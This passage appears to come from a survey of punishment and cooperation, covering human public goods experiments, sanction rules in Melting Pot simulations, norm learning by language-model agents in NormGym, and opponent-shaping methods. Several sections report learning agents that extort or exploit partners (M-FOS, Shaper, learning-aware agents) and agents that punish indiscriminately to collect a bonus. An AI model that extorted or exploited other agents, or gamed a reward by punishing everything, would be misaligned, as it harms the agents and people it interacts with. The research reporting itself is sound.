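The long-run gain also depends on fines doing no lasting damage. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) give the example of a band of hunters who punish a member for not helping in a fight. If punishment leaves both the offender and the punisher weaker for the next day's hunt, the band catches less food and becomes weaker still. In the standard experiment, everyone starts each round with a full new endowment, so even a heavy fine doesn't reduce what the group can produce later.

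These results suggest that resets have a cost the earlier thresholds leave out. If a reset erased the expectation of punishment and the group had to re-establish it with fines, fixed groups like those in Zurich would make a loss for the first three rounds after each reset. With a reset every three rounds, punishment would never pay for itself, even if every fine reached the right offender. A group whose members still expected punishment after a reset could avoid most of this cost.

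### Strangers in a game with no known end

In *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, Camera and Casari (2009) studied games with changing partners and an uncertain end. They divided 160 students at Purdue University into groups of four and randomly paired the members of each group in every round of a prisoner's dilemma. If both students cooperated, they earned 25 points each, and if both defected, they earned 10 each. If only one defected, the defector earned 30 and the partner 5. After each round, the game continued with probability δ = 0.95. Every student played five games, and no two students were in the same group more than once.

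In the basic version, students saw only what their current partner did and did not know who that partner was, as in Kandori's model. With these payoffs, the threat that defection will spread through the group can deter defection if δ is at least 0.443. Cooperation averaged 59.5%. The researchers compared this with three other versions. One let students give up 5 points after each round to take 10 from their partner. The other two showed everyone's choices, one without names and one with fixed identification numbers.

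| Version | Cooperation | Share of the possible gain from cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Own encounters only | 59.5% | 0.595 |
| Everyone's choices, no names | 58.6% | 0.586 |
| Own encounters, with fines | 74.2% | 0.652 |
| Everyone's choices, with identification | 81.5% | 0.815 |

Information about defections did not help unless students could tell who had defected. Without names, students were reluctant to defect against everybody because of one person's behaviour. A record without names should still have helped in theory, because it let everyone respond to a defection at once, which lowers the required δ from 0.443 to 0.25.

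When students could identify their partners, they mainly avoided cooperating with people who had cheated them personally and tended to ignore how a partner had treated others. Because it was mainly victims who punished offenders, whom they recognised by name, an offender that changed its name in such a group would escape most of the punishment.

Fines produced almost as much cooperation as names did, but fining was costly. Cooperation rose from 59.5% to 74.2%, which would have raised the share of the possible gain by 0.147 if fining had been free. The share rose by only 0.057, so the cost of fining offset about three-fifths of the benefit.

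Unexpectedly, fines also changed the punishers' behavior more than the defectors'. Cooperators fined defecting partners 58% of the time. Defectors who were fined were slightly more likely to cooperate in the next round than those who were not (34.5% against 24.1%), but this difference was less clear once the researchers controlled for other influences. Cooperators who had fined a defector cooperated in the next round 75.5% of the time, compared with 46.7% for those who had not. Fining seems to have let victims respond to the defector without turning against their next partner, who was probably someone else. Bigoni, Camera and Casari found in *Strategies of cooperation and punishment among students and clerical workers* that the option to fine also raised cooperation among office workers, who otherwise cooperated less than students.

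Cooperation was lower in larger groups. When Camera and Casari ran the basic version with 14 people instead of four, and only one game, cooperation averaged 23.6%.

### When a finished game begins again

Without punishment, contributions in public goods games usually decline from round to round. In *Why Free Ride?* (1988), James Andreoni tested whether this happens because people gradually learn that free-riding pays. He had groups of five play ten rounds, then made a surprise announcement that the game would start again. Contributions jumped after the restart, though people who had learned to free-ride should have kept doing so. Economists call this the restart effect. The increase lasted in fixed groups but was brief among strangers. Rachel Croson repeated the test with groups of four in *Partners and Strangers Revisited* (1996) and again found a clear jump in fixed groups.

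The restart effect shows that contributions don't decline simply because people learn the game, but researchers disagree about what causes the effect. One explanation is that a self-interested member of a fixed group may contribute early to encourage the others, then stop as the end approaches. A restart puts the end ten rounds away, which makes contributing worthwhile again. This fits the stronger effect in fixed groups, but it doesn't explain why strangers in Andreoni's experiment responded at all, since they gained nothing by encouraging people they would soon leave.

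Another explanation is that people contribute if they expect others to, and a restart revives this expectation. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute the decline in contributions to people who want to match others but give slightly less. Suppose everyone in a group starts by giving 10 tokens and then gives 80% of the previous round's average. Contributions fall to 8, then 6.4, and reach about 1.3 by the tenth round, though nobody has become more selfish. If a restart leads everyone to expect 10 again, contributions return to a high level and the same decline begins. This explains the brief rise among strangers, but not why fixed groups respond more strongly, unless their members have more confidence in one another. Both explanations may be partly right.

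A fresh start can help a group as well as harm it. It can end a cycle of disappointment and retaliation that nobody wants to be the first to break, much as amnesties do in Ellison's model. But unless something else changes, cooperation soon declines again.

Fehr and Gächter's experiment also included a restart, but with new rules. After ten rounds, the students heard that a "new experiment" would begin, and the experimenters either introduced or removed punishment. Contributions jumped at once when punishment was introduced, and in six fixed groups they started higher than in the first round. Contributions fell immediately when punishment was removed, and among strangers they went from about 12 tokens to less than 2 within eight rounds.

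Ten rounds of enforced contributions had therefore not created a lasting habit. The students remembered all ten rounds, but they knew that nobody could fine them any more, so they behaved mostly like agents who weigh the risk of punishment. If the experimenters had removed the punishment stage without telling them, contributions might have lasted longer, because the students would have had to discover the change.

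### Punishing cooperators and striking back

Punishment doesn't always support cooperation. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same experiment with students in 16 cities. According to National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders*, students played anonymously in groups of four for ten rounds, with 20 tokens each per round and a common pot that grew by a factor of 1.6. In some cities, people fined almost only those who contributed less than they did. In others, they fined generous contributors as heavily as free-riders, which the researchers call antisocial punishment. With punishment, average contributions ranged from 5.7 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston, and in some cities punishment did not raise contributions. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation, though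 comparing countries can't establish that these caused it.

Some of this punishment may be revenge. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, students knew how much they had lost to fines but not who had imposed them. Questionnaires suggested that some free-riders guessed the high contributors had fined them, and fined high contributors in the next round. The software listed contributors in a new order each time, so these students could easily fine someone who had never punished them. A few others fined cooperators in advance because they expected to be fined.

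Nikos Nikiforakis examined open retaliation in *Punishment and Counter-Punishment in Public Good Games* (2008) by adding a third stage in which people could fine those who had fined them. They retaliated against about a quarter of all fines. Cooperators then became less willing to punish, contributions collapsed, and groups earned less than groups that couldn't punish at all. Some of the retaliation seemed to be revenge, and some an attempt to discourage further fines.

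Hiding punishers' names protects them from targeted retaliation, but it also shields those who punish cooperators and may redirect revenge to innocent group members. Most of the successful experiments hid the names and gave offenders no direct way to respond. Outside the laboratory, a person who confronts a stranger has no such protection. *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations in the field*, a study of everyday encounters between strangers, found that people did not punish larger violations more, although its survey suggested that larger violations bothered them more. They also worried more about retaliation when the violation was larger.

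### Agents without human motives

A reinforcement learner trained only on its own reward is more like the money-maximising player in Fehr and Gächter's prediction than like their students. If fining lowers its reward and only the offender's later partners benefit, training will make it less likely to fine. To get altruistic punishment from such agents, designers would have to reward punishment directly or train them in a setting where punishers benefit. Language models might reproduce the human pattern in the same public goods game because they have learned from human writing, whether or not anything in them corresponds to anger.

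The effect of a fine on its target depends much less on human motives. Any agent that seeks reward and expects the three one-point fines in the earlier example does better by contributing. Identification doesn't depend on emotion to be useful either, though the reluctance to punish a whole group for one member's defection might depend on it. Software agents without that reluctance could make more use of a record without names than the students at Purdue did, but they would also bring down cooperation faster after a mistake.

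People and artificial agents may both return to their opening behaviour after a restart, but for different reasons. People remember how the first game ended and try again anyway. An agent with fixed weights and an empty short-term memory starts over only because it has no record of what went wrong. If its policy is to open with cooperation, it will do so after every reset, even against a partner that remembers exploiting it.

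A learner could retaliate without resentment if it found that doing so made a particular neighbour less likely to fine it again. This would work only if the neighbour stayed in the group, remembered the retaliation and could recognise the learner.

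## Removal and respawn within an episode

In the experiments with people, punishers took money from offenders. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several learners share a simulated world, designers often make punishment a physical act. One agent fires a beam at another, and the target loses time, points or both. The target usually returns soon, and the rules for its return determine how severe the punishment is and how long others can tell that it happened.

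### What a removal costs

Allelopathic Harvest, an orchard with coloured berry patches, is a standard example. It is one of more than 50 simulated worlds in Melting Pot, which Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) describe in *Melting Pot 2.0*. Sixteen players share the orchard for 2,000 steps. A first hit from the beam, or zap, freezes a player for 25 steps and leaves a visible mark. A second zap within 50 steps removes the player for 25 steps and deducts 10 points. If no second zap lands in that time, the mark fades.

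An agent that earns 0.2 points a step loses 15 points each time it is removed, 5 from the 25 steps it misses and 10 from the penalty. It can lose up to 5 more during the freeze before removal. If the agent earns 0.2 a step by only eating but would earn 0.15 if it also did its share of the planting, free-riding earns it 400 points over a whole episode instead of 300. Its neighbours would have to freeze and remove it five times, at the full 20 points each time, to cancel that gain.

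A neighbour that punishes gives up little reward by comparison. It must wait four steps between zaps, so hitting the offender twice takes about six steps, worth 1.2 points, plus the time needed to reach the offender.

An agent loses less from missed time when it is removed towards the end of the episode. With 10 steps left, it loses only 2 points this way, and the penalty of 10 makes up most of the sanction. A first zap carries no penalty, so at that stage the agent loses at most 2 points. An agent that could tell the episode was about to end would therefore have less reason to avoid a first zap, which is a mild form of the last-round problem. Some other Melting Pot games avoid a known ending by stopping at random. After 1,000 steps, they end with probability 0.1 after every further 100 steps.

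In Territory, another Melting Pot game, players claim walls by painting them, and each claimed wall gives its owner an average of 0.01 points a step. Two zaps remove a player for the rest of the episode, and all its walls become unclaimed. The table compares the two removal rules for an agent that earns 0.2 points a step, the average reward from 20 walls in Territory.

| Steps left in the episode | Removal for 25 steps and a penalty of 10 | Permanent removal |
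|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 | 200 |
| 75 | 15 | 15 |
| 10 | 12 | 2 |
| 1 | 10.2 | 0.2 |

Permanent removal is a much heavier sanction early in an episode than at the end, when it is almost no sanction. It stops the offender completely, but the offender can't use the lesson until a later episode. It also gives neighbours a reason to zap unrelated to misconduct, because they can take over the removed player's walls. One of Melting Pot's tests adds a player that does nothing, which makes it an easy target. Agapiou and colleagues warn that dividing its land could upset the tacit borders between the other players. Orchard players also have selfish reasons to zap, since a frozen neighbour eats no berries. Counting zaps therefore doesn't show how many were punishments.

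### Marks and colours as short-lived records

The environment stores the mark, so no agent has to remember the first zap. Any agent that meets a marked player can see that somebody has recently punished that player, and can remove the player with one more hit. The mark does not show what the player did or who zapped it, and it lasts for only 2.5% of an episode. Even if a mark stayed on a player through its removal, it would fade within 25 steps of the player's return.

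A player's colour gives others better evidence of what it has been doing. Planting a berry turns the player that berry's colour, and eating tends to turn it back to a neutral one (grey in Vinitsky and colleagues' version), so a grey player has probably been eating without planting. The researchers compare a grey player to a child with chocolate on its face, whom an adult can scold without having seen the theft.

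Respawning therefore does little to protect a persistent free-rider. Soon after it returns and resumes eating, its colour identifies it as a free-rider, even to agents that have never met it. But no mark or colour shows how often a player has offended, so the others can't easily punish a fifth offence more heavily than a first. The removed agent sees a black screen for 25 steps while its short-term memory keeps running, so it could connect the blackout with what it did beforehand.

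Agents can also learn to manipulate a visible record. In an early version of the orchard, once one berry colour covered most of the field, planters had little left to replant, so they turned grey when they ate and others mistook them for free-riders. The planters learned to recolour berries rapidly just to avoid this. Vinitsky and colleagues then changed the rule so that players turned grey less often as one colour took over.

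### Learning to punish before learning to obey

The agents in these worlds begin with no concept of rules or punishment. They receive an image and choose basic actions such as stepping forward, turning or firing. To enforce a norm, an agent must learn to recognise an offender, approach it and aim. To comply, it must work out which of its own earlier actions led to a zap.

Delay makes the second task harder. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, using a foraging game in which eight agents gather berries of 24 colours. Berries are plentiful and worth 4 points each. One colour is poisonous, and an agent that eats it gets only 1 point from every berry, starting 100 steps later. The poison harms only the agent that eats it, so this isn't a social dilemma, but the agents still have to learn both to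 enforce and to comply.

An agent may eat many other berries during those 100 steps, and only colour distinguishes the harmful one. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Köster and colleagues used, a loss 100 steps away counts 37% as much as an immediate one. Their software also split experience into 100-step segments for training, so a poisonous berry and the start of its effect never fell within the same segment. The learner could connect them only through its estimate of future reward.

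With a taboo, eating the berry lowers an agent's score sooner. When an agent eats a forbidden berry, the other agents see it change colour, but it can't see this mark itself. Any agent that hits it with the beam takes 35 points from it and gains a net 15. Hitting an unmarked agent also takes 35 points from the target, but the punisher loses 20. One successful hit clears the mark. The 35-point penalty is worth almost nine berries and can come soon after the offence.

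Köster and colleagues compared populations with no taboo, with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and with an additional taboo on a harmless berry, which they call a silly rule. Agents never learned to avoid the poison without a taboo. When there were one or two taboos, agents learned in a consistent order. They first stopped hitting unmarked agents, which had been losing them points, and then got better at hitting marked ones. They began eating fewer forbidden berries only after that, because breaking a taboo brings no penalty until others enforce it.

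The silly rule helped, even though it protected nobody. At first, agents with two taboos broke them more often and punished one another more than agents with one taboo did. Their violations then fell faster and to a lower level, and they spent less time poisoned. They also earned more in total in the middle of training, even though each justified punishment reduced the group's total by 20 points (the target lost 35 and the punisher gained 15). This difference in earnings did not last to the end of training.

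*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the study, argues that this happens because enforcement skills transfer between rules while compliance skills don't. An agent spots, approaches and hits a marked player in the same way whatever the player ate, but learning to avoid pink berries doesn't help it avoid blue ones. A silly rule gives agents more practice in enforcement, and better enforcement makes every rule easier to learn. In the 2020 experiments, this benefit tended to be larger with more berry colours or a longer delay before the poison took effect, though it did not rise steadily with either.

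The foraging game leaves out second-order free-riding, because its designers rewarded agents for punishing. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, tested how much that reward matters. Groups of five learning agents played prisoner's dilemmas in episodes of ten rounds and could fine one another after each round. With each fine, the punisher lost 10 points and the target lost 3. An agent that fined a defector got back 7 points in one version, for a net loss of 3, and 12 points in the other, for a net gain of 2.

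When punishing defectors brought a net loss, no population learned to punish or cooperate, even if agents could choose partners by public reputation and improve their own by fining defectors. When punishing brought a net gain, every type of population learned to cooperate. Both results fit the earlier prediction about agents trained only on their own reward.

### How agents agree on what to punish

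In both experiments the designers decided what counted as an offence, whereas Vinitsky and colleagues wanted agents to develop that classification themselves. In their orchard, half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half get 2 for green and 1 for any other. The agents must plant enough and settle on a colour despite these different preferences, or they will undo one another's work.

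Their second game, Clean Up with Startup Problem, poses the same two difficulties. Agents eat apples, which grow faster when someone cleans up pollution. There are two types of pollution, and cleaning both equally is no better than cleaning neither. An agent takes on the colour of the type it last cleaned and turns grey after eating 21 apples in a row without cleaning.

Agents in these games keep their rewards and policies private but share a record of each time one agent had another within range of its beam. The record contains what the first agent saw just before it acted and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire as approval. This is a small-scale version of a shared database of conduct, except that it records how agents judged one another and does not include labels for which behaviour was wrong.

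Each agent uses the record to train its own classifier, a neural network that estimates how likely the group is to disapprove of what the agent is looking at. Write Ψ(c) for the estimated probability of disapproval given a view c, and let z be 1 if the agent with that view fired and 0 if it did not. Over M such occasions, training reduces the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/M) Σ [z log Ψ(c) + (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c))]

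If an agent fired, that occasion adds about 0.11 to the sum when the classifier had put the probability of disapproval at 0.9, and about 2.3 when it had put it at 0.1. Confident mistakes therefore add the most to the sum, and training moves the estimates towards what the group punishes.

The agent receives a bonus α for firing when this estimate, Ψ(c), is at least 0.5, and a penalty β for firing when it is lower. It receives neither if it doesn't fire. In the orchard, α was 0.2 and β was 0.4, which is small compared with the reward for a berry. In the cleaning game they were 1 and 2, so a zap that earned the bonus added as much reward as an apple. The bonus gives these agents a motive to punish that they would otherwise lack. Agents get no bonus for complying and learn to do so only because they lose time and points when zapped.

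Vinitsky and colleagues ran the orchard 20 times and the cleaning game 10 times, comparing agents that had the classifier with agents that used the same learning algorithm without it. With the classifier, the leading berry colour came to cover more than half the field on average, and agents got more reward in both games, even after subtracting the reward lost to zaps. The number of zaps in the orchard hardly changed, but agents did better there because they directed their zaps at free-riders and planters of the wrong colour.

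The classifiers also reinforce behavior that began by chance. If agents happen to plant blue berries early and zap free-riders, the classifiers learn to label planting blue as approved, and the bonus rewards agents for enforcing it. Some groups settled on blue although every agent would have earned more from red or green.

In the cleaning game, agents that trained their classifiers only on zaps they had observed themselves earned more than agents without classifiers, but less than agents that used the public record. With fewer examples, each agent probably formed a less accurate picture of the norm. Earnings also fell slightly when the bonus and penalty were both 0.9. An apple was then worth more than the penalty, so an agent could gain by zapping a well-behaved rival and taking its food.

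### Forgetting what to punish

The third variation had a much larger effect. In the main experiments, each classifier stopped learning partway through training, after 50 million steps in the cleaning game and 100 million in the orchard. When Vinitsky and colleagues let the classifiers in the cleaning game keep learning, the group's earnings rose sharply at first and then declined.

One explanation they offer is that once agents have mostly stopped free-riding, the public record contains few cases of anyone punishing a free-rider. The classifier keeps adjusting its weights to fit the remaining cases and can lose the distinction it learned earlier, which machine-learning researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Free-riding can then return among agents that no longer classify it as an offence.

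Their other explanation is that learning agents sometimes zap at random. If free-riding disappears faster than these mistakes do, most of the remaining zaps hit cooperators. Suppose agents zap 80% of the free-riders they meet and, by mistake, 5% of the cooperators. If 400 of every 1,000 encounters are with free-riders, 320 zaps hit free-riders and 30 hit cooperators. If only 10 are with free-riders, 8 zaps hit free-riders and about 50 hit cooperators.

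This shift can distort the estimates of even a classifier that fits the record perfectly. Zaps are rare, so the training procedure gives them as much total weight as all the occasions when agents did not zap. With the numbers above, the best-fitting estimate of the probability that the group disapproves of a cooperator rises from 0.09 to 0.46, although agents treat cooperators exactly as before. At 0.5, agents would start to earn the bonus for zapping cooperators.

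Vinitsky and colleagues could not establish which explanation was right, and both processes may have contributed. Either would make a successful norm unstable among agents that keep learning. People in the long experiments described earlier kept contributing with hardly any punishment, but a neural network that continues to train on recent events may need regular examples of offences to keep recognising them. Permanently removing an offender takes away a source of these examples, because the offender can no longer respawn and free-ride again.

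Freezing the classifier prevents the forgetting, but it also fixes what the group counts as an offence. Agents then can't learn to punish a new kind of exploitation or to stop punishing something harmless. How they punish and comply can still change, though the frozen classifiers continued to predict the group's zaps fairly well.

Dasgupta and Musolesi found signs of a similar problem when they compared direct punishment, in which players judge their own partners, with third-party punishment by randomly chosen outsiders. Groups with third-party punishment learned to cooperate sooner and ended up cooperating more, but they never stopped fining cooperators. Cooperation may have spread so quickly that agents met too few defectors to learn whom to fine.

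Groups with direct punishment started worse, with widespread defection and many fines on cooperators. Defectors remained common, so agents had many chances to learn that fining them was profitable, and they learned to fine almost nobody else. These groups earned the most in total despite cooperating slightly less. In the version where punishing a defector was profitable, a justified fine reduced the group's total by only 1 point (the target lost 3 and the punisher gained 2), while a fine on a cooperator reduced it by 13. Groups that used both kinds of punishment cooperated most and earned least, because they had twice as many opportunities to fine someone by mistake.

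In groups with direct punishment and random partners, cooperation rose and fell in small cycles. As defectors became scarce, agents punished less, which let some free-ride again, and punishment then increased in response. Letting agents choose partners by reputation smoothed out these cycles.

In the foraging game, some populations with only the useful taboo learned not to hit unmarked agents but later relapsed, while no population with the extra silly rule did. The additional practice may have made the skill more stable, but Köster and colleagues did not determine the cause.

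*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) also uses a fixed classifier. Each agent first trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would harm it most, and treats those actions as defections. It then freezes the network while it learns how to behave. This avoids forgetting, because the definition of an offence no longer depends on whom agents have recently punished.

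A formula then sets the fines, with larger ones for more harmful actions. An agent becomes less likely to fine another if earlier fines failed to reduce defection. For example, if fines failed in three of four earlier periods, the chance of a fine for the next defection falls to one in four. In a two-player game about collecting coins, the agents together earned about 24.6 points, compared with almost nothing when an untrained network identified the defections.

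Tang and colleagues also tested a method by Yaman and colleagues that, like the design of Vinitsky and colleagues, rewards agents for punishing in line with the group. This reward can lead agents to punish too much instead of too little. In the coin game, both agents punished every action to collect the reward and never learned to collect coins.

But their own method avoids second-order free-riding only because the agents can't choose whether to punish. It also stops fining offenders that don't respond. This avoids useless fines, but a defector that ignores fines for long enough will face fewer of them. An agent that returned from each removal with no memory of its punishment could look just as unresponsive, and its neighbours would gradually stop fining it.

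### Learning a norm on arrival

The networks in these experiments learned by trial and error over many episodes. A language-model agent that joins an established group has much less time to learn. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such newcomers could work out a hidden rule from how a group behaves and whom it punishes.

In each test, a newcomer spends 200 steps in a simulated place, such as a café or a shop, with five to nine scripted agents. It has simple tasks, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The group also has an arbitrary rule, for example that people must queue in a zigzag or may use only a certain door. Nothing physically prevents the newcomer from breaking the rule, but any agent that breaks it gets a red X that everyone can see for one step. The newcomer also loses points for its own violations. Afterward, it writes down what it believes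 the rule is and faces new situations guided only by that belief.

The researchers counted a test as a success only if the newcomer finished its tasks without breaking the rule. Across 50 rules, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of tests, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. Opus 5 completed 95.7% of the tasks, so few of its failures came from not finishing them. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its success rate rose to 90.7%. Conventional reinforcement learners succeeded in at most 12.7% of tests after a million training steps on each rule.

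The models learned mainly from their own violations. They improved less after seeing others punished, and hardly at all after seeing others obey. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed it had to keep its distance from members of other social groups. Over 56 steps it saw other agents break this imagined rule 173 times without punishment, but it abandoned the belief only after it was penalized itself. Human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or about equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

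Li and colleagues tried to train a small model to overcome this weakness. Its success rate on rules it had not seen rose from 0% to at most 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from others' behaviour.

The red X lasts only one step, so the newcomer also needs a record of it. The software kept a permanent list of observed violations in the model's context, along with the last ten steps. If a restart erased that list, a model that learns mostly from its own violations would probably have to break the rule again to relearn it, and those repeated violations would harm everyone else in the group.

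*NormGym* tests whether newcomers obey a norm, but not whether they would help enforce one. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that language models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters enforced cooperation poorly in a public goods game, tending to punish high contributors more than low ones. Revenge could not explain this, because the pattern appeared in the first round, before anyone had been punished. The option to punish raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens among humans but lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens among the models.

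## What survives the end of an episode

When an agent respawns during an episode, its neighbours can still see its colour and may remember removing it. But when an episode ends in the orchard, the reset returns players and berries to their starting positions and clears all marks and colours. It also clears each agent's short-term memory, so no agent has any record of who ate without planting, who zapped whom, or why.

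Only an agent's weights survive the end of an episode, and they store tendencies rather than records of particular events. An agent that repeatedly loses points after eating without planting becomes less likely to eat without planting in any later episode, whoever its neighbours are, but it does not learn that one particular neighbour punished it.

### Paying in one episode and gaining in the next

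Weights usually change after the episode in which the punishment took place, which creates a problem for the punisher. In the earlier three-player game, A and B contribute, C keeps its unit, and A can pay 0.3 to fine C 1 unit. Suppose an episode lasts ten rounds and C doesn't react to fines during it. Defecting earns C 1 a round after fines, while contributing, which C occasionally tries at random, earns 1.5. After the episode, C's learning algorithm updates its weights to favor contributing, and C contributes throughout the second episode. Ignoring C's few random contributions in the first episode, A's rewards are as follows.

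| | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A never fines C** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **A fines C in every round of episode 1** | 7 | 15 | 22 |

Fining C gains A 2 units over the two episodes, and gains B 5 although B gives up nothing. But an ordinary reinforcement learner adds up its rewards only to the end of the current episode. A's algorithm compares the 7 units earned in episodes with fines to the 10 earned in episodes without them, and makes A less likely to fine. The 15 units in episode 2 don't correct this, because the algorithm credits them to A's actions in that episode, when A fined nobody. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) describes this as a general weakness of standard reinforcement learning: an agent gets no immediate feedback for changing how others will behave after their next update.

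The example also favors A, since a single update rarely changes an agent so completely. If ten fines raised C's chance of contributing by only 10 percentage points, A would gain 0.5 units in each later episode and need six episodes to recover the 3 units it spent. If A had stopped fining, C might well return to defecting before then.

In the experiments described earlier, designers avoided this problem by rewarding agents for punishing. Zhou and colleagues also use a bonus, but theirs depends on how the other agent has behaved. Their agent, the Reciprocator, keeps a running balance of how much the other agent has raised or lowered the Reciprocator's expected reward, minus how much the Reciprocator has raised or lowered the other agent's in return. Its bonus is this balance multiplied by the effect of its latest action on the other agent's expected reward. If the balance is −2, an action that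 lowers the other agent's expected reward by 1 earns a bonus of −2 × −1 = 2. The balance then moves to −1, so repeating the punishment would earn a smaller bonus.

Zhou and colleagues tested the Reciprocator in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives −1 a round and mutual defection −2. Two ordinary learners averaged −1.98 each. When an ordinary learner faced a Reciprocator, both averaged about −1.05. But cooperation came and went in a version with sampled moves. Once the other agent became predictable, the Reciprocator's bonus faded and it began to exploit that agent, until the other agent's defections revived the bonus. The Reciprocator still maximises its reward within single episodes, so its objective doesn't measure whether its punishments improve later episodes.

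### Shaping what another agent learns

Other researchers have changed the objective to include later episodes. An agent can then choose its actions partly for their effect on what another agent learns, which is called opponent shaping. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 with a method called LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness).

An ordinary learner, or naive learner, changes its weights in whatever direction would earn more against its opponent's current weights. A LOLA agent first predicts the opponent's next update and then looks for the direction that would earn more against the updated opponent. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, write the rule as

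φᵢ ← φᵢ + α ∇Rᵢ(φᵢ, φⱼ + Δφⱼ)

Here φᵢ and φⱼ are the weights of the agent and its opponent, Rᵢ is the agent's expected reward, α is the step size, and Δφⱼ is the predicted update to φⱼ. The symbol ∇ is the direction in which changing φᵢ raises Rᵢ fastest. Because Δφⱼ depends on how the agent plays, the agent gets credit for a punishment that teaches its opponent to cooperate. Pairs of LOLA agents learned tit for tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

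LOLA needs access to the opponent's weights and learning rule, or a good model of them. It also treats every opponent as a naive learner, even another LOLA agent, and looks only a few updates ahead. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2021) derives a more general rule that accounts for an agent's effect on its own later learning and on other agents' learning. In a simple zero-sum game, leaving out the effect on others made the agent perform worse as training went on. But Lu and colleagues report that a method based on this rule could handle only seven successive updates in the prisoner's dilemma.

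"Model-Free Opponent Shaping" introduces a method, M-FOS, that treats a whole episode as one move in a larger game. After each episode, the environment resets, the opponent updates its weights in its usual way, and the M-FOS agent chooses a policy for the next episode. The agent aims to maximize its total reward over 100 episodes. It learns by trial and error which policies lead the opponent to change in ways that increase this total, without needing to know how the opponent learns.

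Against naive learners, M-FOS discovered a profitable form of extortion that William Press and Freeman Dyson had described mathematically in 2012. With the payoffs used earlier (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 when only one player defects), one such strategy is to defect whenever the partner has just defected and to cooperate with probability 5/7 whenever the partner has just cooperated. Against this strategy, a partner earns 1 a round by always defecting and an average of 5/7 × 2 ≈ 1.43 by always cooperating. When the partner always cooperates, the extortioner averages 5/7 × 2 + 2/7 × 3 ≈ 2.29. A partner that learns from reward therefore learns to cooperate and accept the smaller share.

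In Zhou and colleagues' tournament, M-FOS averaged −0.65 against a naive learner, while the naive learner averaged −1.88, hardly better than mutual defection. Two M-FOS agents playing each other averaged −1.01 each, close to full cooperation. Zhou and colleagues object that M-FOS must train against opponents whose weights can be repeatedly reset to their starting values. This is easy in a simulation but unlikely to be possible with somebody else's agent.

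*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) introduces a simpler agent, Shaper, whose advantage comes directly from keeping its short-term memory for a whole series of episodes, while the other players' memory is cleared at the start of each one. Shaper can therefore compare how its partner behaved before and after an update. In a Melting Pot version of the prisoner's dilemma, Shaper earned 22.4 points an episode and its naive partner 21.5, while naive learners without a shaper earned between 5.6 and 7.0. In a coin-collecting game, Shaper earned 4.6 and its partner lost 3.4. The same method can thus teach a partner to cooperate or exploit that partner, depending on which earns Shaper more points.

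### Giving later episodes their proper weight

Shaper learns by evolution, trying random variations of its weights and favouring those that earn more. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to train such an agent by ordinary reinforcement learning. The method groups episodes into longer units called meta-episodes. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, each meta-episode contains 20 episodes of ten rounds.

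A naive learner in this set-up sees only the current episode and updates its weights after each episode. The learning-aware agent sees every move since the meta-episode began, up to 200 rounds, and updates its weights only when the meta-episode ends. Its training ignores the signals that mark the end of each episode, so rewards earned after a reset count towards actions taken before it. Nobody tells the agent what kind of partner it faces.

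The naive learner plays 16 copies of each episode in parallel and bases its update on all of them. Suppose the agent loses 1 point by punishing in one copy of the first episode, and the resulting update raises the agent's reward by 0.01 points per episode in every copy. Over the 19 remaining episodes, the agent gains 16 × 19 × 0.01 = 3.04 points, about three times what it lost.

An algorithm can easily fail to account for this. According to Meulemans and colleagues, the M-FOS update averages later rewards over the copies but counts the current episode's reward in full. In the example, it would weigh a loss of 1 against a gain of 0.19 and discourage the punishment. Their method, COALA-PG, also divides the current reward by 16, so it weighs a loss of about 0.06 against the gain of 0.19.

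This correction made a large difference when Meulemans and colleagues trained agents in a mixed pool, where 75% of partners were naive learners and the rest were learning-aware. Agents trained with COALA-PG cooperated with one another, while groups trained with the M-FOS update in the same pool ended up defecting against one another.

Agents trained only against naive learners extorted them, first leading them to cooperate and then exploiting them towards the end of the meta-episode. The end of the meta-episode works much like a known last round because the agent's objective includes nothing that happens afterwards, so extending the horizon over 20 episodes moves the last-round problem to the twentieth episode.

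Without the naive learners, the learning-aware agents defected against one another. Learning-aware agents keep the same weights throughout a meta-episode, so when two of them play each other, neither can observe that punishment or reward changes what the other learns. Naive learners update after every episode, so a learning-aware agent can observe this effect when it plays against them.

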